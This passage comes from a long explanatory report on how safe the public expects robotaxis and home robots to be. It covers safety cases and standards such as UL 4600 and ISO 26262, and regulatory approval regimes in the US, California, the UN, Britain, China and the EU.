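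Overconfidence doesn't fully explain people's demands on self-driving cars. In the third study, with 1,925 people, half first read about people's tendency to overrate themselves. That half then rated themselves safer than 61% of drivers on average, compared with 73% for the others. They also required less safety of human drivers, but not measurably less of self-driving cars. Across both groups, people wanted a self-driving car to be safer than 79% of drivers on average, and a human driver to be safer than 68%.

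Trust may explain part of this gap. Liu and colleagues asked 292 Chinese students to imagine a taxi ride with either a human driver or a self-driving car, each exactly as safe as the average driver. The students were less willing to accept the risk of the self-driving car, and lower trust explained the difference better than fear or dread did.

People also react strongly when something that should protect them causes harm. Shariff and colleagues describe an experiment in which people preferred a vaccine with a 2% chance of not working over one with a 1% chance of not working and a 0.01% chance of causing harm. They warn that people may react the same way when a self-driving car kills somebody if companies have promoted the cars mainly as a way to save lives.

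### Blame when a person and a machine both err

Experiments on blame suggest that people do not always judge machines more harshly than humans. For *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020) asked participants to rate blame and causal responsibility, on a scale up to 100, for imaginary crashes in which a car killed a pedestrian. In some of the crashes, a human and a machine shared control, so that one drove and the other could step in.

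When only the human or only the machine made a mistake, people put more blame on the one that made it, and it made no reliable difference which one that was. When both made mistakes, people blamed the machine less than the human. In a study of 382 people, the machine's average blame score was 76 when it drove alone, 59.5 when a human supervised it and 48.5 when it was the backup for a human driver. The human's score was about 17 points higher than the machine's in the first two studies, but less than 3 points higher in a later study of 2,000 people. The size of this gap seems to depend heavily on the case or the participants.

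The Uber crash in Tempe fits this pattern. Both the software and the safety driver failed, and a prosecutor cleared Uber of criminal liability. Awad and colleagues worry that juries could be too lenient towards the makers of faulty systems that a human supervises. A robotaxi has no safety driver to share the blame, so its maker may face a harsher reaction to the same software error.

### Surveys since 2025

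In a February 2026 survey of 5,119 American adults, 71% said they would be uncomfortable riding in a driverless car and 7% said they would be very or extremely comfortable, according to Pew Research Center's *5% of Americans say they've ridden in a driverless car* (2026). Among those who had already ridden in one, 40% said they would be very or extremely comfortable.

Comfort with riding in self-driving cars varies between countries. Auto Express' *Brits lead the world in hating self-driving cars* reports a YouGov survey in which 43% of people in Singapore said they would be comfortable doing so, compared with 31% in the United States and 20% in Britain. More than 60% of the British respondents expected driverless vehicles to harm jobs, so a better crash record would not answer all their objections.

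In a Cox Automotive survey, 64% of people who had never used a robotaxi wanted it to be "significantly safer" than a human driver, according to Marketplace's *Americans are warming up to the idea of autonomous vehicles, survey finds* (2026). But 27% of respondents worried that robotaxis might be too cautious. Scripps News' *More Americans are open to robotaxis, but many still have concerns* reports that 18% of respondents had used one. That looks high for the whole country, since Pew found 5%, as did a survey of 1,280 people in Los Angeles County, where Waymo operates, according to *USC Survey Finds Angelenos Wary of Driverless Cars* (2026). Cox may have reached people unusually interested in the technology.

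People who use a service or see it often may be more positive about it. *From Trial to Deployment* (2025) surveyed people about robotaxis in full commercial service. About 66% of respondents agreed that the robotaxis were safe, but about 77% thought regulation needed to improve. A poll by the campaign group SAVE-US found that 36% of people in Austin considered driverless cars safe, compared with 25% in Dallas and 22% in Houston, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Poll: Texans support autonomous vehicles, but want stronger safety standards*. Austin's figure was the highest even though Waymo cars had repeatedly passed stopped school buses there.

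### What these answers cannot predict

These findings don't show how many people will use robotaxis. In the Cox survey, 83% of riders said riding had improved their opinion, but people who choose to ride are probably already more open to the idea. To isolate the effect of experience, researchers would have to offer rides to a random half of a group and survey everyone before and after. Price and waiting time also affect how many people ride, and a company can fill its cars even if most people don't ride. Even the 7% of American adults who told Pew they would be very or extremely comfortable amount to nearly 19 million people.

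The fact that people ride in robotaxis does not show that the public accepts the risks. Passengers choose to ride, but a cyclist next to a robotaxi may be one of the 71% who would be uncomfortable riding in one.

### Choices between victims

The Moral Machine, an online study published in 2018, is the best-known experiment on the ethics of driverless cars. Participants around the world made about 40 million choices about whom a car with failed brakes should kill, for example an elderly passenger or a child crossing the road. They generally preferred to save humans over animals, more lives over fewer and the young over the old. These choices provide little evidence about how safe people require driverless cars to be.

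The main objection is that drivers rarely have to choose between victims. A real car can't predict for certain who will die on each path, and braking is usually the best option for everyone. The crashes in Tempe, San Francisco and Santa Monica involved prediction errors or questions about speed, not a choice between victims. Everyday driving raises other ethical questions, such as how much room to leave a cyclist. *Principles and Reasons Behind Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025) asked experts about situations like these. One expert pointed out that comfort can affect safety, because a passenger who feels unsafe may intervene and create a new danger.

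### The case for not waiting

Strict standards can also lead to more deaths. Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND modelled 500 possible futures, and in all of them, introducing driverless cars early saved more lives in the long run than waiting until the cars were nearly perfect. In one example, introducing the cars in 2020, when they are 10% safer than human drivers, saves 1.1 million American lives by 2070, while waiting until 2040, when they are nearly perfect, saves 580,000.

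In a simpler version with invented figures, a country would have 400,000 road deaths per decade with human drivers. The number of lives saved in a decade is then 400,000 × the driverless share of traffic × the reduction in risk.

| Decade | Launch now: share, reduction, lives saved | Wait ten years: share, reduction, lives saved |
|---|---|---|
| First | 20%, 10%, 8,000 | None |
| Second | 40%, 50%, 80,000 | 20%, 90%, 72,000 |
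| Third | 60%, 90%, 216,000 | 40%, 90%, 144,000 |
| Total | 304,000 | 216,000 |

The early launch saves 88,000 more lives, but only 8,000 of all the lives it saves are in the first decade. The rest depend on the cars improving and more people using them. If the cars were 10% more dangerous than human drivers at first, the early launch would still save 288,000 lives. If they stayed that dangerous, it would cause 48,000 more deaths over the three decades.

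Waiting for safer cars could also save more lives than deploying earlier if it led people to trust the cars more. If the safer cars made up 40% of traffic in their first decade and 60% in their second, they would save 360,000 lives.

### Objections to early deployment

Early deployment may shift risk onto people who never agreed to it. The net 8,000 lives saved in the first decade could mean 12,000 fewer deaths in vehicles and 4,000 more among people on foot. Defenders of early deployment can reply that pedestrians never agreed to share the road with drunk drivers either, and that waiting exposes them to those drivers for longer. This is a good reply only if no group's risk rises, and the risk to road workers might rise if robotaxis keep driving into closed lanes.

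An average also doesn't show the risk of many cars failing at once. If a shared flaw had a 1% chance each year of killing 5,000 people in one day, it would add only 50 deaths a year on average, far fewer than the 800 a year saved in the first decade. But Liu and colleagues point out that people are less willing to accept a technology that could cause a catastrophe. A company can limit this danger by updating a few cars at a time, though not if the flaw is already in the whole fleet.

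A 10% improvement in safety is also hard to detect, because showing a 10% drop in deaths would take roughly four times the 11 billion miles needed to show a 20% drop. The 10% threshold is less relevant for Waymo than it was in 2017, because Waymo's drop in injury crashes is much larger, but other companies have published too little to show whether they have passed the threshold.

Early deaths could also turn the public against the technology. Kalra warned that a backlash could halt the industry and cause the greatest loss of life, and concluded that the right time to launch is probably somewhere between the two extremes. In the invented example, an early launch would save only 80,000 lives if a scandal took the cars off the road for the second decade and they returned with 20% of traffic. Polls suggest that such a backlash could happen. Shariff and colleagues report that, in American Automobile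 Association polls, the share of Americans too afraid to ride in a self-driving car rose from 63% in October 2017 to 73% in April 2018, the month after the Uber crash.

RAND discloses that Kalra's spouse was co-founder and president of Nuro, a company developing driverless vehicles, and says that this did not influence the report. The model's conclusion depends heavily on its assumptions about adoption and improvement, which readers can change in RAND's online version.

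### Why the argument is weaker for home robots

The case for introducing robotaxis early is that human drivers kill many people. But a robot that folds laundry more safely than a person would prevent few injuries, because people are rarely hurt folding laundry.

Suppose a million home robots would prevent 100 serious injuries a year by taking over jobs that involve ladders and hot pans. If each robot seriously injured someone once in 1,000 years of use, together they would cause 1,000 such injuries a year. To cause no more injuries than they prevent, each could seriously injure someone at most once in 10,000 years. By the zero-failure rule, showing this would take about 30,000 robot-years without a serious injury.

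Robots that lift patients or prevent falls could have a stronger case for being allowed some risk than robots that only save time, because they might prevent injuries that already happen. Saving time also has value, though, and people accept some risk from kettles and stepladders. Surveys about home robots mostly measure how people feel about the robots, which is little help in judging how many injuries people would accept. In a survey of 1,159 people by the German digital industry association Bitkom (2026), 48% were open to having an AI-controlled humanoid at home and 47% were against it, according to Süddeutsche Zeitung's *Roboter im Haushalt*. Among those interested, 60% could imagine it helping with cooking and 55% with looking after people who need care.

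TechRadar's *Robots and data centers face stiff resistance in Britain* reports a survey by the technology company Hexagon of 18,000 people in nine markets. In Britain, more respondents worried about hacking or misuse (53%) than feared that a robot could malfunction and hurt someone (41%).

In a survey of about 1,300 Germans, GFU and Oliver Wyman's *Hier sind die Roboter* (2025) found that people are especially wary of robots around children. An adult who buys a robot can weigh the hours it saves against the danger, but a toddler in the same home bears the risk without having any say. Waiting for a safer model mostly means the family spends more time on chores.

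## Safety cases and engineering standards

A company about to launch a robotaxi may have test miles, simulations, a proof about following distances and surveys of what the public wants, but somebody still has to decide whether this evidence is enough. Many developers organise it in a safety case, which UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023) describes as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a product is safe for a particular use in a particular environment. The method is older than driverless cars. After explosions on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988, a British public inquiry recommended that offshore operators submit safety cases to their regulator.

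### A small safety case for school buses

A claim is a statement that could be false, such as "the car stops for school buses". Evidence is a test result, a record or a calculation. The argument is the explanation of why the evidence supports the claim. A thousand successful stops support the claim only if the tests resembled real school runs, including those on dark winter mornings, and the argument has to show that they did.

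The claim also has to include where it applies and a maximum failure rate. A hypothetical example is that in Austin, with the current software, the car illegally passes a stopped school bus in fewer than one in 10,000 encounters. Four sub-claims could support this claim.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | What would defeat it | Monitoring after launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| The car recognises the bus and its signals in time | Recorded encounters that people have labelled | Too few recordings with low sun or a partly hidden bus | Reports from the cameras on school buses |
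| The car can stop before it reaches the bus | Braking tests on wet and dry roads | Worn tyres, or a bus just around a bend | Logs of how far from the bus each car stopped |
| The car waits until the signals are off | Simulated stops of different lengths | Another rule makes the car move on | Staff check video of cars moving off near a bus |
| Remote staff do not wrongly send the car on | Test questions with known answers | Blurred images or tired staff | Later comparison of each answer with the video |

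The monitoring should not depend on the software it checks. If a car fails to recognise a school bus, its log will not record the bus, so the company needs another source, such as the school district's cameras.

A failure of any one sub-claim can make the car pass the bus, so their failure rates add up. If the sub-claims share the allowed failure rate equally, each may fail once in 40,000 encounters. By the zero-failure rule, showing this takes about 120,000 trials without a failure, or 60 weeks of driving for a fleet that meets 2,000 stopped buses a week. Simulation can supply the trials much faster, but the safety case then needs a further claim that the simulated buses are realistic enough. The target for remote staff is easier to check. If the car asks for advice in one encounter in 100, staff may answer one question in 400 wrongly, and about 1,200 correct answers in a row would be enough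 to show that they meet this target.

In safety engineering, a defeater is a reason to doubt a safety case. If the case claims that a car stops for school buses, a video of the car passing one contradicts the claim directly. Wrong labels on the test recordings would make the evidence unreliable. Even with correct labels, recordings made only on sunny days wouldn't show that the car stops in other weather. In 2025, Waymo's cars stopped for school buses and then drove on because of another rule, so a safety case that covered only recognition and braking would have missed the fault.

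UL 4600 also calls for safety performance indicators, measurements that show whether a claim still holds after launch. Koopman points out that one incident need not invalidate a safety case, because it may be the rare failure that the case allowed for. At an assumed 2,000 encounters a week, a fleet that only just meets the one-in-10,000 target would average 1.4 violations in seven weeks and have a 1.4% chance of five or more. Five would therefore be a reasonable alarm level for the claim, though a company could still investigate every violation. Waymo linked 12 citations over about seven weeks to its 2025 fault. At the same encounter rate, a fleet that only just met the target would have about a three in 100 million chance of that many.

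### How Waymo approves a release

Waymo has published its method for building a safety case, but not the case itself. *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, 2023) gives the top-level claim as "absence of unreasonable risk". It divides hazards into those from the vehicle's design, those from its driving and those from running the service, such as maintenance and remote assistance. For each test method, Waymo has to justify the pass criterion and then give credible evidence of meeting it. In the simulated crashes, for example, it must justify choosing an attentive driver as the benchmark and show good results against it. A table beside each argument lists its limitations and the alternatives Waymo rejected.

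*Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) sets out twelve criteria for approving a release. Several concern driving, including predicted crash rates, behaviour near pedestrians and cyclists, compliance with traffic law, and stops that hold up other traffic. Others concern whether engineers have finished work such as hazard analysis, security checks and dealing with bugs. The school bus claim would come under compliance with traffic law. Engineers turn each road rule into a testable requirement, and for priority rules they compare the car's predicted performance, such as its success rate per encounter, with a target.

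Each test method has an owner, who reports on the new release. A committee of senior leaders then makes a recommendation, and a safety board decides. The board can limit the release to certain conditions, cap the fleet's mileage in each city or spread the launch over time. The board has no formula for combining the twelve results into one score. A single failed indicator seldom determines the decision, although single events have blocked whole deployments.

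This flexibility is reasonable, because nobody knows how to combine a cybersecurity weakness and a crash rate into a single measure. But the paper gives no numerical targets, on the grounds that industry and regulators must first agree on what to measure. Outsiders can therefore learn what Waymo checks, but not how many illegal passes of school buses it would accept. In a blog post, Waymo (2025) acknowledges that developers have not agreed on how to build a safety case.

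### A case for a car that takes instructions

SimLingo, the driving VLA that takes instructions from passengers, needs a safety case that covers what people might ask for. Yu and colleagues list five functions, including reaching the destination and rejecting dangerous instructions, and nine situations, such as changing lanes and reversing. They then work out what could happen if a function fails in one of these situations.

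They turn the results into two templates, called patterns, one for arguing that a car rejects dangerous instructions and one for arguing that it accepts safe ones. Engineers fill in the details of their own vehicle and attach evidence to the lowest-level claims. The second template matters because a car that rejected every instruction would satisfy the first.

The SimLingo safety case applies only to the driving simulator CARLA, where the car senses with a camera and other road users behave randomly. It cannot support a claim about real streets, where the lens gets dirty and other drivers react to the car. Yu and colleagues also leave ambiguous and deliberately misleading instructions to future work, although passengers will often give ambiguous ones. For example, "Pull over here" could mean the bus stop or the space just beyond it.

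The patterns also need someone to label each instruction as safe or dangerous in its context. Designers can do this for a simulated scene, but in traffic the car must judge this itself, and the safety case mainly has to show that it can.

### Standards for road vehicles

Engineering standards set out the work and evidence expected of a careful developer. Most are voluntary unless a law or a customer requires them.

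| Standard | Subject | Status |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Faults in vehicle electronics and software | 2018 edition; third edition in draft |
| ISO 21448 | Harm without a fault | 2022 edition |
| UL 4600 | Safety cases for vehicles without human supervision | Third edition, 2023 |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | AI in road vehicles | Published in 2024 |
| ISO 10218 | Industrial robots | Revised in 2025 |
| ISO 13482 | Service robots | 2014 edition; replacement in final draft in June 2026 |
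| ISO 25785-1 | Balancing robots in workplaces | Committee draft in June 2026; publication planned for 2028 |

ISO 26262 deals with faults, such as a broken sensor or a programming error. Engineers rate each hazard by its severity, how often the car is in situations where it could cause harm, and how easily people could control it. The ratings determine a level from A to D, with D requiring the most rigorous work. A fault that could kill people in everyday driving gets level B if nearly all drivers could prevent the harm by braking. In a driverless car, nobody is there to brake, so the same fault may get level D.

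Learned models fit poorly with ISO 26262, under which engineers write requirements for each piece of software and check the code against them. A neural network can miss a school bus in low sun even if it contains no programming error and the computer runs it perfectly. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) is revising the standard part by part. Its catalogue lists the software part as a draft that national members are reviewing, while the part on production and operation was still a working draft in June 2026. UL Solutions' *What to Expect with Version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024) predicted that the new edition would cover AI and appear no earlier than 2027.

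ISO 21448 covers hazards such as a car failing to detect a bus. Developers look for conditions that trigger dangerous behaviour, such as low sun, and then improve the system or restrict where it drives. They also have to argue that the dangers they haven't found are rare enough, which is difficult for a neural network whose weaknesses nobody can list in advance.

The Good–Turing method from statistics can estimate what share of future events will be of a kind not yet seen. It divides the number of kinds of event that have occurred exactly once by the total number of events. If testers have recorded 1,000 dangerous events, and 20 of them were the only one of their kind, about 2% of future dangerous events will be of a new kind. The estimate holds only while the roads and the software stay the same. Waymo likewise considers how often it still discovers new situations with a high potential for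 injury.

*Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (2026) argues that ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 are not enough for driverless cars, and recommends supplementing them with UL 4600 and ISO 5083. UL 4600 sets no maximum crash rate. It lists the topics a safety case must address, but developers choose the tests and the form of the argument. This flexibility suits learned models, which may need new kinds of evidence, but it also means a developer can address every topic with weak arguments.

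ISO/PAS 8800 treats training data as part of the design. Developers have to specify what the data should contain, check it, and argue that the trained model meets its safety requirements. For instance, they have to decide how many examples of school buses are enough, and in what weather. This is harder for a vision-language-action (VLA) model that starts from a model trained on internet images, because the carmaker may not know what those images were.

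Li and colleagues summarise a discussion among experts who, despite such difficulties, wanted to extend established methods such as hazard analysis to learned systems rather than discard them. The experts also noted that a car may have to cross a double yellow line to avoid a hazard, so even a claim that it obeys traffic law needs exceptions.

### Standards for robots

Under ISO 10218, the installer of an industrial robot assesses the risks of its particular task and reduces them with fences, speed limits, emergency stops or the separation distances described earlier. The 2025 revision added classes of robot with different safety requirements, and rules on cybersecurity. A learned policy can operate within these safeguards, because a separate speed limit applies whatever the policy outputs. The task assessment is the weak point, because an installer can assess the risks of moving boxes but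 not of every job that somebody might later ask a VLA to do.

The 2014 edition of ISO 13482 covers personal care robots. ISO says the replacement will cover service robots in personal and commercial use, and will base its requirements on the conditions in which people and robots touch. Engineers can measure how hard a robot presses against someone, but writing a requirement for every object that a robot should keep away from a toddler would be much harder.

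ISO began work on ISO 25785-1 because its standards for industrial robots and driverless trucks do not cover machines that must keep their balance. ZDNet Korea's *"휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화* (2026) reports that more than 120 experts from 17 countries are working on the standard and hope to publish it around May 2028.

The draft covers only workplaces that bar or restrict public access. According to ISO, it also leaves out robots whose speed and direction are controlled only by a human operator. The humanoid injuries described earlier happened in places such as a museum and a shopping centre, so this standard would not have applied to them. For home robots such as 1X's NEO, ISO points to standards such as ISO 13482.

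### When the author wants to launch

A written safety case lets critics examine its assumptions, but it can also help a company persuade itself that its system is safe. Favarò and colleagues acknowledge the safety engineer Nancy Leveson's concern that people tend to write safety cases after the work is done and include only evidence that supports the case.

In *Independence and Safety*, Koopman defines reviewers as independent only if they are competent and have no substantial incentive to reach a particular result. Share options that become worthless after a delay would be such an incentive. Koopman imagines an assessor whose boss, the head of engineering, will get a huge bonus if the launch is on time and threatens to fire the assessor for refusing to approve it. Moving the assessor to another department, the highest level of independence in ISO 26262, may not help if the chief executive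 needs the launch to secure the next round of funding.

UL 4600 requires assessors to disclose conflicts of interest and to have taken no part in the development. For life-critical systems, an outside body must also accredit their independence. Koopman is the standard's primary author (Koopman, 2023, *Written Testimony of Dr. Philip Koopman*), so he has a stake in this remedy. The remedy also works only if a negative assessment can stop a launch, and Koopman warns that senior managers may treat such an assessment as advice and ignore it.

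Waymo has different staff write its safety case and run the tests, and another reviewer looks for bias, but all of them work for the company. In November 2025, Waymo (2025) announced that the testing company TÜV SÜD had audited how it manages its safety case and its remote assistance. The auditors found that Waymo's procedures followed industry guides and, for the safety case, the standard ISO 15026-2.

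Waymo described this as an audit of procedures and did not say in its announcement that TÜV SÜD had judged whether the cars were safe enough. Two months later, a remote assistant wrongly answered that a school bus had no active signals. Good training should make such mistakes rarer, but Waymo published no error rate with the audit, so outsiders can't tell how often they happen.

Judging a whole safety case is harder than auditing procedures. *Agile Safety Case Assessments for Autonomous Vehicle Fleets* (2026) calls the methods for it underdeveloped. It proposes comparing a company's arguments with ones that experts have already reviewed, then judging the quality of the evidence. Assessors also need access to the case. According to Land Line's *Expanding autonomous company wants to skip eight safety rules* (2026), a truckers' group objects that a bill in the US Congress would require companies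 to write safety cases but not require the government to verify them.

Koopman (2024) also disagrees with the usual view of what a safety case should prove, and would call a system acceptable only if it meets every one of a set of safety constraints, which can include limits on particular kinds of harm. A fleet that injures far fewer people than human drivers do could still fail because its cars pass stopped school buses. Favarò and colleagues call the choice between overall statistics and behaviour in single events a false one, and say that Waymo uses both.

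The two positions differ most when the results conflict. Under Koopman's definition, one broken constraint makes the system unacceptable, while Waymo's board can weigh a poor result against good ones. Koopman's approach better protects small groups such as schoolchildren and road workers. But the constraints need numerical limits too, because no developer can show that a car will never illegally pass a school bus.

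### Approving the software again after each change

A safety case applies to one version of the software in one setting. Waymo reviews each new combination of the two before deployment, and *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) describes how the company tests candidate software in simulated conflicts as part of this review. Developers can save time by repeating only the tests for claims that an update might affect, but they have to guess those claims correctly. The update behind Waymo's school bus fault changed how the cars predicted other road users' behaviour, and an engineer might easily have overlooked its effect on school buses. The guess is even harder for a single learned network, because retraining can change every parameter.

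Small risks accumulate over many updates. Suppose a developer releases an update every two weeks, and each has a 1% chance of breaking a claim in the safety case without anyone noticing. The chance that this happens at least once in a year is 1 − 0.99²⁶, or about 23%.

A staged release may not reveal such a fault. Suppose an update makes cars illegally pass one school bus in 1,000, and 5% of the fleet runs it for two weeks. If the whole fleet encounters 2,000 school buses a week, the updated cars will encounter about 200 and have an 82% chance of passing none illegally. A simulation of 30,000 encounters would produce about 30 violations, provided it included the conditions that trigger the fault.

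The same limits apply to an update meant to repair a fault. Austin's school district counted five violations after Waymo said it had updated its software to fix the problem, according to FreightWaves' *Why Robotaxis Keep Failing While AV Trucks Take the Slow Road*. A developer can at least turn each real violation into a test that every later version must pass.

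## What regulators require before deployment

In the United States, Waymo's safety board can approve new driving software without first getting federal approval. American regulators mostly step in after something goes wrong, while Britain and the countries that follow United Nations vehicle rules check a system before it goes on sale.

### Self-certification in the United States

American carmakers certify that their own vehicles meet the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, which NHTSA writes. NHTSA says it investigates if a certified car appears to fall short. The standards cover equipment such as brakes, lamps and mirrors, but none specifies how well driving software must drive. A robotaxi converted from an ordinary car can therefore meet every standard without any federal test of how it drives.

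A car without pedals is harder to certify, because several standards assume a human driver. On 3 September 2026, Tesla began charging for rides in Austin in its Cybercab, which has no steering wheel, pedals or mirrors and which Tesla had certified as fully compliant. The same day, NHTSA opened an inquiry covering an estimated 1,000 cars, according to its *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026). Axios' *Tesla's Cybercab triggers regulatory game of chicken* (2026) reports that Tesla's engineering chief had described the agency as a partner, so Tesla may have expected less resistance.

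A week later NHTSA ordered Tesla to answer 21 questions under oath. One is how the car meets the brake standard, which requires a foot control. Another is whether Tesla certified the cars with temporary controls and then removed them, which could break a ban on disabling required safety equipment. For a false answer, Tesla could be fined up to $139 million and the officer who signed it could face up to 15 years in prison (Primary Ignition, *Tesla Cybercab NHTSA Probe Escalates to Sworn Affidavit Demand*, 2026). Tesla replied by the extended deadline of 30 October but marked the whole file confidential (Rivers, *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards*, 2026). By early November NHTSA had not said that the car breaks any standard (UA.News, *Tesla seeks confidentiality for NHTSA Cybercab safety response*).

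Amazon's Zoox also self-certified its robotaxi, which has no pedals, in 2022 (Transport Topics, *Amazon's Zoox gets green light to deploy 5,000 robotaxis*). NHTSA disagreed with its reading of the standards, though Zoox told the agency in a letter that it had acted in good faith. Zoox later accepted an exemption for demonstration rides, on condition that it remove or cover every statement that the vehicles comply with the standards (US Department of Transportation).

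In July 2026 Zoox received a wider exemption, which lets it charge for rides. NHTSA (2026) exempted its vehicle from parts of eight standards until 31 July 2028 because NHTSA judged it at least as safe overall as a car that complies. Zoox may deploy up to 2,500 vehicles a year. It must report crashes and inappropriate stops, keep its remote operators in the United States and publish maps of where it operates, according to The Straits Times' *Amazon's Zoox wins first US approval for paid robotaxis without human controls*. NHTSA can change these conditions as evidence comes in, or withdraw the exemption.

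If Tesla's certification stands, Tesla will face no cap and none of these conditions. The company that admitted its vehicle does not meet the standards would then face closer supervision than Tesla.

NHTSA has proposed dropping the brake pedal requirement for vehicles that humans never drive, but Primary Ignition does not expect the change before 2028. The agency is also funding a three-year, $5 million project to prepare the first federal standards for automated driving, according to NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation*. American law requires such standards to be objective, so two laboratories testing the same car should get the same result. This is easy to achieve for stopping distance but much harder for courtesy towards cyclists.

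### California's permits

States can add their own requirements. In California, a company tests with a safety driver, then without one, and then applies to the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) for a deployment permit. Rules adopted in April 2026 require a safety case and 50,000 test miles at each testing stage for ordinary cars, or 500,000 for heavy vehicles (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). Robotaxi companies must also satisfy the state's Public Utilities Commission (Covington, *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment*, 2026).

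Under the zero-failure rule, driving 50,000 miles without a crash rules out only crash rates above about one per 17,000 miles. Human drivers have roughly one reported crash per 540,000 miles, and a car that crashed 30 times as often would still have a 6% chance of passing the test without a crash. The mileage requirement can therefore screen out very unsafe systems, but any further evidence of safety has to come from the safety case.

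The new rules also give the DMV more options after a failure. Under the old rules, it could only suspend or revoke a permit. When Cruise's cars were blocking emergency crews in August 2023, the DMV had to persuade the company to halve its fleet, according to the California Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). The DMV can now limit where, when and in what weather a fleet operates. Its ban on Waymo's freeway driving was this kind of restriction and left the company's city service running.

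Police can now issue a notice when a driverless car breaks a traffic law. The company has 72 hours to pass the notice to the DMV, or 24 if the officer saw a clear danger of injury. But the rules set no penalty, and the police don't have to send the DMV a copy, so the DMV depends partly on companies to report their own violations.

Other provisions address failures like the San Francisco power cut, when Waymo's cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more and one emergency dispatcher waited on hold for 53 minutes. Companies must now answer emergency crews within 30 seconds. If officials close off an area, companies have two minutes to direct their cars out of it. From 2028, blocking emergency crews for more than half an hour can bring a fine of up to $10,000, according to International Business Times UK's *California Robotaxi Law 2028* (2026). Companies must also report each time a driverless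 car gets stuck in a traffic lane, and whether others in the fleet got stuck at the same time.

### Approval before sale

On 24 June 2026, a United Nations forum adopted its first worldwide rules for automated driving systems (AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS*). Countries voted on identical rules under two treaties. Under the 1958 treaty, a national authority approves a vehicle and the other members accept its decision. The United States, Canada and China are not members of that treaty (CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*). They voted under the second, which lets a country keep self-certification by manufacturers.

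The regulation under the 1958 treaty is not yet in force. UN News (2026) expected it to take effect in about a month, but a later notice from the United Nations (2026) gives members six months from 28 July 2026 to object. It will take effect in late January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them object.

A system has to drive at least as well as a competent human, and its maker has to demonstrate this with simulation, track tests and trials on real roads. There is no single pass mark. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes the approach as a safety case, and GlobalAutoRegs reports that the rules also rely on the company's safety management and on monitoring after launch. Officials therefore have to judge a long technical argument written by the company that wants to sell the car. If one country's authority is too lenient and approves an unsafe system, the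 other member countries have to accept that approval.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 also requires authorisation before deployment. The government must write safety principles that aim to make self-driving vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and to make roads safer overall. Officials will need a measurable benchmark for such drivers, perhaps a computer model of an attentive one. The company behind the system is responsible for how it drives, and commits a crime if it withholds or falsifies important safety information. This offence is meant to deter omissions like those in Cruise's first reports on the woman its car dragged. The government plans to bring the Act fully into force in the second half of 2027.

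China combines national and local approval. Under a pilot scheme that began in November 2023, carmakers put a model through product tests and then a trial on designated roads. In December 2025 the industry ministry approved two Level 3 cars, one at speeds up to 50 km/h in Chongqing and the other at speeds up to 80 km/h in Beijing. Cities license robotaxi services, and the authorities can freeze new licences, as they did after the Wuhan outage.

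| System | Evidence before launch | Who judges it | After a serious failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| US self-certification | Declaration that the equipment meets the standards | The maker | Inquiry, recall or fine |
| US exemption | Evidence that the vehicle is as safe as a compliant one | NHTSA | Tighter conditions or withdrawal |
| California | Test miles and a safety case | State DMV | Restrictions, suspension or revocation |
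| UN 1958 treaty, from January 2027 | Safety case, audit and tests | A national authority | Correction or loss of approval |
| Britain, from 2027 | Evidence of meeting the safety principles | The government | Fines, suspension or loss of authorisation |
| China | Product tests and limited trials | Ministries and cities | Suspension or a freeze on licences |

### Checking before or after launch

Self-certification works well when a standard is precise, as with stopping distance, because false claims are easy to catch and honest makers don't have to wait for official approval. It works badly for driving skill because there is no federal standard for it.

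Its supporters can point out that recalls are fast. In July 2026 NHTSA's administrator wrote to developers about driverless cars that got in the way of emergency crews, and Zoox then recalled all 105 of its vehicles because they might not detect heavy smoke. Waiting for approval also does harm if the new cars are safer than the drivers they replace.

But under a recall system, regulators discover many dangers only after people are hurt, and a larger fleet injures more people before a flaw is fixed. Suppose a flaw injures one person per 10 million miles, regulators notice it after three injuries, and the repair takes four weeks. A fleet that drives 4 million miles a week would reach three injuries in about seven and a half weeks and injure one or two more people during the repair. A fleet ten times as large would reach three injuries in about five days and injure about 16 more people during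 the repair.

Prior approval can catch such a flaw before deployment, but only if the examiners' tests include the conditions that trigger it. Approval also applies to one version of software that may change within weeks. Requiring it for every update would slow urgent repairs, but if regulators had reviewed only the first version, they would have missed the update that sent Waymo's cars past school buses. Public trust is another argument for approval. The California Assembly cites a poll for a road-safety group in which 61% of Americans said minimum government safety requirements would address their concerns about driverless vehicles.

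### Rules for robots

The EU's Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027. Manufacturers can assess most machines themselves, but an independent body must assess safety components that use machine learning and have "self-evolving behaviour". A learned camera system that stops a robot arm when someone approaches could fall under this rule. A vision-language-action model (VLA) that only chooses which box to lift probably would not, if a conventional speed limiter protects the people nearby.

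This gives makers a good reason to keep safety functions separate from the learned policy. The rule suits semantic safety less well, because a maker that says it relies on its model to keep knives away from toddlers may need an independent assessment, while one that makes no such claim may avoid it. It is also unclear whether "self-evolving" covers a network that stops learning before it goes on sale.

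The EU's AI Act adds duties such as risk management and human oversight for high-risk AI. A 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus, postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone uses, such as software that screens job applicants, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. Under the original Act, the later group includes robots' safety components that need an independent assessment. During the negotiations, the European Parliament wanted only machinery law to govern these components, so that makers would not face checks under two laws. Under either approach, a robot maker has no AI Act duties for a safety component before August 2028, so the Machinery Regulation matters more for at least 18 months.

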